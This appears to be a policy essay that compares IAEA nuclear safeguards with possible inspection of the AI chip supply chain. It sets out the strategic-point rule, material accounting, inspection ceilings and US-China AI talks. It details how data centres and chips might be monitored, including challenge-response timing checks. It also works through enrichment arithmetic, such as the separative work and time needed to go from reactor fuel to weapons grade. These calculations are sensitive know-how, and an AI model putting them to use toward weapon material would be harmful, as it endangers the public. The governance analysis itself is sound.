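# Applying the strategic-point rule of nuclear safeguards to the AI chip supply chain

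## The two supply chains and the proposal to compare them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards, a system of accounting, measurement and inspection, to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors concentrate on the stages and locations from which a state could most readily obtain weapon material. Some AI governance researchers have asked how far the nuclear example applies to the chips that train and run large AI models, which also come from a long supply chain with a few unusually important steps. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) devotes an appendix to the analogy between uranium and "compute" (computing power). Judging the analogy requires knowing roughly what happens along each chain.

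### The nuclear fuel cycle

Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Mines and mills ship uranium as a concentrated oxide powder called yellowcake. The next step needs a gas, so conversion plants turn the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when mildly heated.

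That step is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. In a modern plant, the gas runs through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, each of which slightly separates the lighter molecules from the heavier ones and passes the result to the next. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce either. Enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes about two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade, because most of the work goes into removing most of the uranium-238 at the beginning.

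Fuel fabrication plants turn the enriched gas into a solid oxide, press it into ceramic pellets and seal the pellets in metal tubes, which they bundle into fuel assemblies. In the reactor, the uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, the other material from which states have built bombs. Used fuel typically contains about one per cent plutonium, but it is mixed with waste too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. In reprocessing, operators chop up the used fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium chemically. Few countries do this on a large scale, and most store their used fuel instead.

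A state can therefore produce weapon-usable material at two steps, enrichment (if it runs the plant to high levels) and reprocessing. Some research reactors use highly enriched uranium, and some fabrication plants mix separated plutonium into new fuel, but that material came from an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Anyone holding yellowcake still needs one of these plants to turn it into weapon-usable material. The IAEA's legal rules for choosing where to inspect build on this difference between the steps.

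### The AI chip chain

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, sold as a package of logic and memory. The supply chain starts with design, when engineers work out how billions of transistors will connect on the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculation. They produce a computer file, and the largest sellers of AI chips don't own factories that can make the die from it.

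Toolmakers supply the machines used to make chips. Like the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, these machines don't become part of the product. A lithography machine projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer that has a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other tools lay down thin films, etch parts of them away and inspect what remains.

Wafer fabrication happens in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Each wafer goes through many hundreds of operations over some months and comes out carrying a few dozen large logic dies.

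High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made in a parallel branch of the supply chain. Memory makers fabricate thin memory dies in their own fabs, stack them, and run tiny vertical connections through the stack. The stack feeds data to the logic die, which would otherwise be idle much of the time. The two branches meet at an advanced packaging plant, which mounts logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a densely wired base. The AI chip becomes a single object that someone could number and box only at this step.

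Testers then remove the faulty chips. Server makers mount the good ones on boards with ordinary processors, network links, power supplies and cooling, and ship them as servers or whole racks. In the data centre, an operator connects the racks into a cluster and uses it to train models or run them for users. Sastry and colleagues point out that doing either on a large scale often takes thousands of chips in one cluster and a lot of electricity.

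The number of firms varies widely from step to step. The counts below are approximate and cover only firms that can do the step for advanced AI chips at commercial scale.

| Step | Firms in 2026, roughly | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design | About twenty, with one far ahead | Nvidia; also AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei |
| EUV lithography | One | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Other major tools | About five large ones | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron |
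| Wafer fabrication | Three or four | TSMC; also Samsung, Intel, SMIC |
| HBM | Three, with Chinese entrants behind | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | About five | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung |
| Testing and server assembly | Ten to twenty | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron |
| Data centre | About ten very large operators, hundreds of smaller ones | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta |

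The chain is thus narrow in the middle and wide at the end. It is also geographically concentrated. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market (chipmaking under contract for other firms) at over 78 per cent and calls South Korea dominant in HBM. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance. The foundry figure also includes chips for cars and phones, so it does not measure Taiwan's share of AI chips, but few in the industry would dispute the general picture.

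In the nuclear fuel cycle, a single material changes form as it moves through the chain, and at two known steps it can become usable in a bomb. The chip chain assembles separate parts, and it is much less obvious at which step, if any, the product becomes something an agreement would be meant to control.

### Verification and export control

Governments already intervene a good deal in the AI chip supply chain, mostly through export controls, which deny goods to other countries without needing their consent. Verification, by contrast, means checking that a party is keeping commitments it has accepted. IAEA inspectors can enter an enrichment plant because the state that owns it has agreed to let them in, while an American official who refuses a licence to sell AI chips to China is enforcing American law.

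Washington think tanks treat verification and controls on chips as separate areas of policy. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) made 23 recommendations for managing the automation of AI research. Six concern verification technology, including a proposal to build a data centre whose operations outsiders could fully verify. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are listed separately, as ways to extend the American lead. IFP's proposal that intelligence agencies develop "unilateral means" of monitoring AI compute does not fit neatly into either category, because it would be a way of checking on a country without asking its permission.

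This distinction affects which stage to choose. A government trying to deny others access to chips looks for a step that it and its allies monopolise, most obviously EUV lithography, whereas an inspector looks for the step where a count or a visit reveals most about whether a promise is being kept. These may or may not be the same step. Much of the writing on chips is about chokepoints, and showing that a step is a good chokepoint is only part of showing that it is a good place to inspect.

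### Where the inspectors would stand

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have proposed an international agreement to limit AI computing power. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties will not trust one another, so verification is a key part of the design, and it relies partly on tracking AI chips.

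Sastry and colleagues focus on chips because the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms, and its output, a trained model, are easy to copy and share and so very hard to control. Hardware is physical, and they identify four properties that make it easier to control. Large clusters are detectable. Owners can exclude people from using a chip, as they cannot with a published algorithm. Officials can measure and report quantities of computing power. The supply chain is also concentrated, above all in design, EUV lithography and fabrication. The mechanisms they sketch include an international registry of AI chips, though the co-authors differ widely on which mechanisms they would want.

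Sastry and colleagues also concede that some specialised models, including military ones, could be dangerous while needing little compute, and that inspectors of large-scale hardware would miss them. They would still leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. The comparison with uranium therefore applies only to industrial quantities of high-end chips, and an agreement of this sort would cover only the risks that depend on such quantities.

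Inspectors could not watch the whole AI chip supply chain. Its design offices, fabs, packaging plants, server factories and data centres are spread across several continents, and most of what they do is ordinary business that their owners would like to keep secret. Inspectors might instead focus on data centres, where the computing takes place; fabs, which every logic die has to pass through; or memory and packaging, where the parts come together. Or the sceptic may be right that no stage of the chip chain resembles enrichment closely enough for the nuclear rule to be useful.

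### How things stand

No agreement limiting compute exists. The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most, have so far only arranged a second set of talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed later that year that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed with the change of administration in Washington.

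The current dialogue dates from President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Asia Society analysts thought it telling that Washington put out no matching statement. The first exchange took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States that month, the two sides agreed on another round in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, China's state news agency reported in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026).

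None of this sets a limit on anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the September summit closed without a formal AI agreement. Elias Mercer reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that in mid-November the talks had not yet taken place, and public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The Asia Society analysts expect a year or two of work towards a looser set of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty, because neither government yet has a body that combines knowledge of frontier models with the authority to act on it. A compute agreement would need such a body on each side, whichever stage the inspectors watched.

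Pressure for something stronger has come from inside the industry. By IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* dates the request to 28 July 2026. IFP found the word "pace" vague and suggested it mean setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and, once a company crosses one, steering its chips and staff towards serving users or safety work. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would have to know what a company's chips were doing, not just how many it owned.

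Researchers from the two countries have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start from the lessons of earlier cooperation and ask how broad goals for AI governance could become "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Chip inspection seems to belong mainly to the last. They acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will require more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Neither government has adopted the paper.

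In the same month, ten governments signed an agreement about the AI supply chain itself, the San Francisco Declaration. It is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to reduce dependence on vulnerable supply chains and expand trusted production (ITIF, 2026). *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They propose to coordinate more closely on sensitive technologies and supply-chain security, including efforts against unauthorised transfer. This cooperation among partners is closer to export control than to verification. China did not sign, and its official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, responded with an article titled *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global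 AI Cooperation* (2026). Taiwan, home to the largest maker of advanced logic dies, and the Netherlands, home to the only seller of EUV machines, did not sign either.

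## What nuclear inspectors mean by a strategic point

The strategic-point rule comes from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model agreement usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian nuclear work. Each state signs its own agreement with the IAEA, based on INFCIRC/153. The objective of safeguards, set out in paragraph 28, is to detect any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time, and to deter states from trying. Diversion "for purposes unknown" also counts, so inspectors who find material missing don't have to prove that anyone was building a bomb.

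### Stages and points

INFCIRC/153 contains two ideas that are easy to run together, one about stages of the fuel cycle and one about places inside plants.

Paragraph 6(c) directs the IAEA to concentrate its checks on the stages that involve material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made". The agency should keep checks on other material to a minimum, provided that this doesn't hamper its work. The provision is a rule for dividing up a limited inspection budget, and it appears in a list of ways to save money, next to statistical sampling and the use of walls and containers to mark out accounting areas.

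Paragraph 116 defines a strategic point as a location that the IAEA selects while examining a plant's design, and the UK government (2024) reproduces this definition in its own agreement with the IAEA. Under normal conditions, all the strategic points together provide "the information necessary and sufficient for the implementation of safeguards measures". Some of them are key measurement points, which paragraph 108 defines as locations where nuclear material appears in a form that makes its flow or inventory measurable. These are typically the inputs, outputs and stores. At other strategic points, the IAEA may have only a camera or a seal.

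The word "sufficient" matters to the plant's owner because the list of strategic points limits inspectors as well as guiding them. Under paragraph 76(c), inspectors on a routine visit have access only to the agreed strategic points and to the accounting and operating records.

Nearly every nuclear plant has strategic points, even plants that handle nothing close to weapon material. A power station running on low-enriched fuel has them at its fresh fuel store, its reactor and its used fuel pond. Asking which step of the chip chain is "the strategic point" therefore confuses a strategic point, a place inside a site where an inspector may go, with a strategic stage, the step that deserves the most effort. The drafters of a compute agreement would have to choose a strategic stage and also set the strategic points at every site the agreement covered.

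Paragraph 6(c) covers enrichment less directly than people tend to assume. In a booklet on safeguards in practice, the IAEA (1985) took the paragraph to mean highly enriched uranium and plutonium, wherever they are. Its inspectors concentrated on used fuel at ordinary power reactors, on fresh fuel at reactors that run on plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and on stocks of both materials at research reactors and processing plants. On that reading, a reactor's storage pond qualifies, but an enrichment plant that makes only low-enriched reactor fuel does not, because it holds no material that could readily become a weapon. The reason to watch such a plant closely is what its machines could produce. The IAEA (2014) later used looser wording, telling its members that it would go on concentrating on "the sensitive stages of the nuclear fuel cycle", a phrase that easily includes enrichment.

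### What the agreement covers

IAEA safeguards under INFCIRC/153 cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, not just the material in enrichment and reprocessing. Paragraph 6(c) affects only how closely inspectors examine each part of that material.

Paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing from safeguards. Under paragraph 34(c), the full procedures begin when uranium pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making leaves the plant or process that produced it, usually a conversion plant. Inspectors then follow the material through enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and storage until it is consumed, diluted beyond use or practically irrecoverable. Even before the full procedures begin, a state must report most imports of uranium-bearing material and exports of it to states without nuclear weapons, unless the material is for non-nuclear use.

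A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small holdings from safeguards, for example up to one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. It can also take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, once it has arranged with the agency when the material will return.

The unequal treatment includes how much notice sites get and how often they are inspected. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice before a routine visit to a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most others. They may make some visits without notice. The smallest sites get at most one routine inspection a year. Although the document encourages inspectors to concentrate their effort, paragraph 82 lets a state demand consultations if it thinks they are concentrating unduly on particular facilities.

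### How inspectors check a plant

A state must send the IAEA design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new plant. This includes the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route the material will take, and the operator's plans for accounting for the material. Inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches the description.

The IAEA uses the design to mark out material balance areas, for which it is possible to determine every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. The more accurately the operator can measure, the larger an area can usefully be. If a process step is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a special area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without examining the machinery. The IAEA then chooses the key measurement points, when to take stock, and where to put seals and cameras.

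The results go into the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed supplement that the IAEA and the state can change without amending the agreement. Until the supplement names the strategic points, inspectors verifying a state's first declaration may go anywhere that the declaration, or a related inspection, shows there is nuclear material. That gives the state a good reason to settle the list quickly.

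Once the plant is running, its operator keeps a book inventory, adding receipts and production and subtracting shipments and losses. At the end of each accounting period the operator also takes a physical inventory. The difference between the two is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is total increases, Y is total decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a store starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. The book inventory should then be 400 kg. If the operator finds 397 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

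Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on how good the measurements are, so paragraph 30 requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy along with the MUF. In the 1980s the IAEA planned its accounting checks for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion and a less than 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Sealed items such as fuel assemblies should normally produce no MUF at all, while powders and solutions nearly always produce some. (Chips resemble fuel assemblies in this respect.)

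The operator and the state keep the primary accounts, and IAEA inspectors check them. The inspectors compare records with reports, count items, take radiation readings and send samples to the agency's own laboratory.

Between stocktakes, seals and cameras maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what exists and where it is. An inspector who finds a seal intact on a container measured last year doesn't need to measure the contents again. Seals and cameras also help against tricks that could defeat a simple count. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists several, including borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. If a seal is broken, inspectors resolve the doubt by measuring again. Most anomalies turn out to have innocent causes, so a broken seal alone doesn't prove wrongdoing.

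If the IAEA cannot do its job through routine visits, it can seek a special inspection and ask for access beyond the strategic points. The IAEA needs the state's agreement, but its Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay when the matter is urgent.

### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors can't look for every missing gram, so the IAEA uses a threshold called a significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency can't rule out someone making one nuclear explosive device. It allows for losses in processing and manufacture, and is different from a critical mass. The agency also estimates each material's conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. The table lists the values from the IAEA glossary.

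| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
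| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes of uranium | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and made the non-nuclear parts of the device. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

Detection time, the time available to catch a step towards a weapon, determines how often inspectors need to visit. Under the 1985 guideline, it should be of the same order as conversion time, but the IAEA adapted this to conditions at each plant and to its own resources. Its goals for checking stocks ranged from up to four weeks for unused fuel or other fresh material containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, to twelve months for low-enriched and natural uranium. The IAEA acknowledged that such figures could not be deduced from physics alone and rested on "technico-political judgement and consensus".

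### The inspection ceilings

Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 sets a maximum for routine inspection at each kind of plant, which shows how the drafters weighed one kind against another. Inspection is measured in man-days. A man-day is one inspector with access to a plant for up to eight hours in a day, and 300 man-days make a man-year.

For most plants the ceiling depends on a quantity E, the plant's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is larger. The unit of E is the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, one multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. A kilogram of 90 per cent uranium therefore counts as 0.81 and a kilogram of 4 per cent uranium as 0.0016, about 500 times less. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms gets one routine inspection a year at most. Above that, the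 yearly ceilings are:

- 50 man-days for a reactor or a sealed store;
- 30 × √E man-days, or 450 if that is more, for any other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent;
- 100 + 0.4 × E man-days for all remaining plants.

The unofficial electronic edition of INFCIRC/153 is missing the symbols from these formulas. The UK government text includes them and has a square root only in the formula for plutonium and more highly enriched uranium. Mistakenly adding a second root would reduce the ceiling for the uranium plant below from 740 man-days to 116.

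| Plant | E in effective kilograms | Yearly ceiling in man-days |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | not used | 50 |
| Plant shipping 1,000 tonnes a year of 4 per cent uranium | 1,000,000 × 0.04² = 1,600 | 100 + 0.4 × 1,600 = 740 |
| Plant separating 8,000 kg a year of plutonium | 8,000 | 30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,680 |

A thousand tonnes of 4 per cent uranium would fuel 40 or 50 large reactors for a year. A reprocessing plant would get roughly eight tonnes of plutonium from 800 tonnes of used fuel. The reprocessing plant's inspection ceiling is more than 50 times that of a reactor and between three and four times that of the uranium plant. Per tonne, the ceiling is about 335 man-days for plutonium and less than one for uranium.

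These are upper limits, and actual inspection falls well below them. In 1982 the ceilings for all activities under safeguards totaled about 43,000 man-days, and the IAEA had agreed with states on about a quarter of that. The agency warned that man-days are a rough measure, since an inspector who visits only to change a camera's film uses as much of the allowance as one who works for eight hours.

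The formula in paragraph 80 bases a plant's ceiling on the material in the plant and ignores what the equipment could do to it, so the formula alone gives no reason to treat enrichment as special. A factory that presses 1,000 tonnes a year of 4 per cent uranium into fuel pellets has the same ceiling, 740 man-days, as an enrichment plant that ships the same amount, although the factory cannot enrich anything. If the enrichment plant also shipped out its leftover depleted uranium, its ceiling would rise by about 160 man-days, even though that material is of little use to a bomb-maker.

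### How close a low-enrichment plant is to a weapon

The reason appears when one works out how much separation a plant has already done. Engineers measure this in separative work units (SWU), which depend on the amounts and enrichments of uranium and not on the type of machine. They assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its enrichment x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the total value of the product and the leftover "tails", minus the total value of the feed. The amount of feed can be calculated because no uranium-235 is lost. The figures below assume that natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235 and the tails contain 0.3 per cent.

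Making one kilogram of 4 per cent uranium takes about 9 kg of natural uranium and 5.3 SWU, while a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 218 kg and 193 SWU. A state could also make that kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from 24.2 kg of 4 per cent uranium. Producing the 4 per cent material takes 128 SWU, and enriching it to 90 per cent takes another 65. The reactor-fuel stage therefore accounts for 128 of the 193 SWU, which is the two-thirds given earlier.

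A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which means about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 per cent.

| Starting material | Amount needed for one significant quantity | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU |
| 4 per cent uranium | 673 kg | 1,810 SWU |
| 20 per cent uranium | 126 kg | 510 SWU |

The plant that ships 1,000 tonnes a year has a capacity of about 5.3 million SWU a year. In theory it could do the remaining 1,810 SWU in three hours, using feed that it produces in six hours. No operator could work that fast, because the staff would have to reconnect the centrifuges or pass the gas through them several times, wait for the flow to settle, and handle a much more dangerous product. But a state could make the same product with one per cent of the plant's machines in about 12 days starting from uranium enriched to 4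 per cent, or about 37 days starting from natural uranium.

Some of the official values seem to give inspectors more leeway by comparison. The glossary's range of 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium seems long for a state with a large modern plant, even allowing for the time needed to turn the gas into metal parts. The significant quantity of 75 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 1,875 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, which is almost three times the calculated requirement before losses.

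Inspectors at an enrichment plant therefore have to check the material accounts and also look for uranium enriched beyond the declared level. An operator could make such uranium from declared material or from feed that never appeared in the accounts. INFCIRC/153 bases its accounting on nuclear material, although an enrichment plant is dangerous because of its equipment.

### The bargain with industry

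The rule took this form partly because governments wanted to protect their nuclear industries. The IAEA's earlier system, set out in INFCIRC/66, dates from 1965. It applied to particular items, such as a reactor or a shipment of fuel that one state had supplied to another, and its procedures differed by type of facility. Inspectors had broad rights within those facilities. They could enter any reactor with more than 60 effective kilograms at any time, as well as any reprocessing, conversion or fuel fabrication plant with more than five effective kilograms.

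That system already concentrated on dangerous material. An annex on conversion and fabrication plants, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book* (2026), directed inspectors to emphasise "uranium of high enrichments and plutonium". The 1972 text kept this principle but changed the limits on scope and access.

The NPT made the change necessary. It required industrial countries without nuclear weapons to put their entire civilian nuclear industries under inspection, while countries with weapons, some of them commercial rivals, did not have to. West Germany and Japan were especially concerned. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to accept safeguards on their own civilian plants, which helped persuade the doubters. Nearly 50 governments then took part in the committee that worked out the model agreement in 1970 and 1971.

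Under the new text, inspectors covered all of a state's nuclear material but saw less of each plant. The IAEA must not hamper economic development or unduly interfere with plants. It may request only the minimum of information and must protect commercial secrets. A state can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. It can also reject individual inspectors, though repeated refusals may go to the Board. Under paragraph 79, the principle behind the ceilings is that even the most intensive inspection should be no more than "necessary and sufficient" to maintain continuity of knowledge. The system is correspondingly small. In 1993 IAEA inspectors worked about 8,200 man-days worldwide, on a safeguards budget of about $65 million.

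The IAEA acknowledged in 1985 that INFCIRC/153 gave inspectors ways to check the material a state had declared but no specific procedure for checking that it had declared everything. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led governments to agree on wider powers for inspectors in the Additional Protocol of 1997.

The bargain also left out the countries that matter most for AI. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so the IAEA inspects only civilian plants that they have volunteered. The British agreement works the same way. The government keeps a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The United States and China have often urged other countries to accept this system, but neither has accepted the full version itself.

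### Five tests for a strategic stage

INFCIRC/153 offers no general method for choosing a strategic stage, but its text and the reasons for it suggest five tests that one could apply to another industry. The stage should be close to the prohibited item, take place at few sites, have measurable output, be hard to duplicate in secret, and be one where inspection puts little burden on other industry.

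Closeness comes from the word "readily" in paragraph 6(c), and one can measure it by the work and time a state still needs to get what the agreement forbids. Separated plutonium needs only conversion and shaping. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent still needs a third of the separative work required for weapons-grade material, and yellowcake needs all of it. This test requires knowing what is prohibited, which is easy under the NPT because it forbids an explosive device. An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would forbid an activity, training above a certain scale, and it is harder to measure how close a chip is to an activity.

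The number of sites matters because inspectors are scarce. Paragraph 78 requires the IAEA to make the most economical use of them, and under paragraph 81 the number and types of a state's facilities help determine how much each one is inspected. The world has more than 400 power reactors and far fewer enrichment and reprocessing plants. An inspector at an enrichment or reprocessing plant sees material on its way to or from many reactors.

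A stage has measurable output when its product crosses a boundary in a form that someone can count or weigh. The definitions of key measurement points and material balance areas both depend on this. Enrichment fits this definition well because the product leaves in steel cylinders that an inspector can weigh, sample and seal. Inspectors rely heavily on the cylinders because conditions inside the centrifuge hall are much harder to follow.

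A strategic stage should also be hard to duplicate in secret, which the 1972 text largely takes for granted. Its strategic points and ceilings exist only at plants that a state has declared, and a complete account of one plant is of little use if the state can build a second unnoticed. Enrichment does worse on this test than on the others because a centrifuge plant can be small and doesn't need much electricity. It qualifies as a strategic stage mainly because it is close to a weapon, and inspectors have had to look for hidden plants by other means.

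The burden on other industry reflects the bargain of 1972, in which watching the sensitive plants closely made it acceptable to leave mines outside the full procedures and to limit inspection of a reactor to 50 man-days a year. The burden is also smaller because enrichment plants sell nearly all their product as reactor fuel, so almost all their customers are in the nuclear industry and already under safeguards. A stage that also supplied makers of phones and cars would create a larger burden, because inspectors would have to examine a great deal of business unrelated to the agreement.

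## The view that data centres are the stage to watch

The argument for inspecting data centres starts from a similarity between enriching uranium and training a model. In Sastry and colleagues' comparison, enrichment turns yellowcake into low- or high-grade uranium, and developers use chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes take a lot of time and money, and in both the operator can stop at a harmless product or continue to a dangerous one.

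Laid out like this, the chips take the place of the uranium. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that the match is inexact, because training processes data, and the chips are only where the processing happens. They offer a closer match, in which a single chip resembles a centrifuge and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. (A rival mapping treats finished chips as enriched uranium and so points to the fab.)

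A single chip, like a single centrifuge, can do very little. Several thousand centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and several thousand chips can run a model for customers or train a forbidden one, with little visible change to the machines. Inspectors at an enrichment plant therefore need to know how far the operator has enriched the uranium, and inspectors at a data centre would need to know what the operator was computing.

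The comparison also fails in places, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors could not trace them with the detectors and measurements they use for uranium. The most serious difference is that a trained model can be copied. Anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that training produces, can use the model without training it, whereas someone who steals the plans for a bomb still needs uranium. Inspecting data centres might stop someone from training a dangerous model, but it would do much less to stop people from using one whose weights had already leaked.

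### An agency built on the comparison

Belfield (2024), also one of Sastry's co-authors, builds on the comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. The agency would grow in five phases. Government AI safety institutes would first test new models, and then pool their methods. Next, governments would agree on common safeguards at international summits, and the agency would then begin to monitor compliance from a distance. Only in the last phase would it try out audits and inspections of data centres. Belfield points out that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before it had INFCIRC/153.

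The inspectors would visit only the largest clusters. They might pick chips or racks at random and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring features. Between visits, those features would do most of the monitoring. In one such method, which Belfield describes for national regulators, the auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a randomly chosen chip. A late reply suggests that the chip is busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the content of the work.

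A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would give governments a reason to join. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield expects the threat to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't rely on a stockpile.

The plan's weak point is its membership. Belfield thinks that mutual suspicion would probably keep China out and that an agency of American allies is more likely. Such an agency could harmonise its members' rules, but it would not inspect China, the country they most wanted to check. A compute agreement between the United States and China would need the plan's data-centre inspections without restricting membership to American allies.

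Belfield also answers critics who say that AI is intangible software and that nuclear methods therefore can't apply. A trained model is indeed intangible, but producing one takes a great deal of equipment and electricity. If past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and analysts use its peak performance as a unit for comparing clusters.)

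### What inspectors could learn only there

Inspectors could learn from a fab's records how many logic dies it has made, and from a packaging plant's records how many chips. To enforce a rule like the research threshold that the Institute for Progress suggested, they would need to know whether a chip has spent the past month training a new model or serving users of an old one, which neither set of records can show.

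In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues ask which stages an agreement should govern, mainly meaning the stages in a model's life, from training through fine-tuning to use. They argue that rules on the earlier, "upstream" stages can shape the whole industry but are too blunt to solve every problem. In their example, a model that helps find software flaws may receive identical requests from a security team and a criminal. No rule about training can separate the two, because the difference lies in who is asking and why.

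Harack and colleagues include controls on chips and chipmaking technology among the upstream measures, which are useful for deciding who can reach a given level of capability. By the same reasoning, a rule at the fab would be even blunter than a rule about training, since it would apply before anyone had decided what to train. Data centres have the advantage of housing both training and most later use of the models.

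Harack and colleagues are more cautious about whether inspectors could enforce such rules than their abstract may suggest. Existing hardware is enough to verify some kinds of agreement, such as one in which states pool chips for a shared project. They answer "No" to whether rules on the computations in data centres could be verified today, and "Yes" to whether they could be after five years of serious effort. Data centres still lack simple, single-purpose verification devices, and the parties lack a jointly checked data centre in which to examine sensitive records without exposing them. Existing chips would help with the joint data centre, because the H100 already supports confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other.

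Checking the equipment is much easier. Harack and colleagues argue that a state can prove what hardware a data centre contains, and how it is connected, with methods already familiar from nuclear arms control. Inspectors would compare the building with its design, identify the machines, and then monitor the entrances. They would visit often at first and later return at random, on challenge, or when the operator replaced failed parts. These arrangements resemble the strategic points of INFCIRC/153. With present technology, inspectors could establish what was in the building but not reliably what it was computing, even with detailed readings of its power use.

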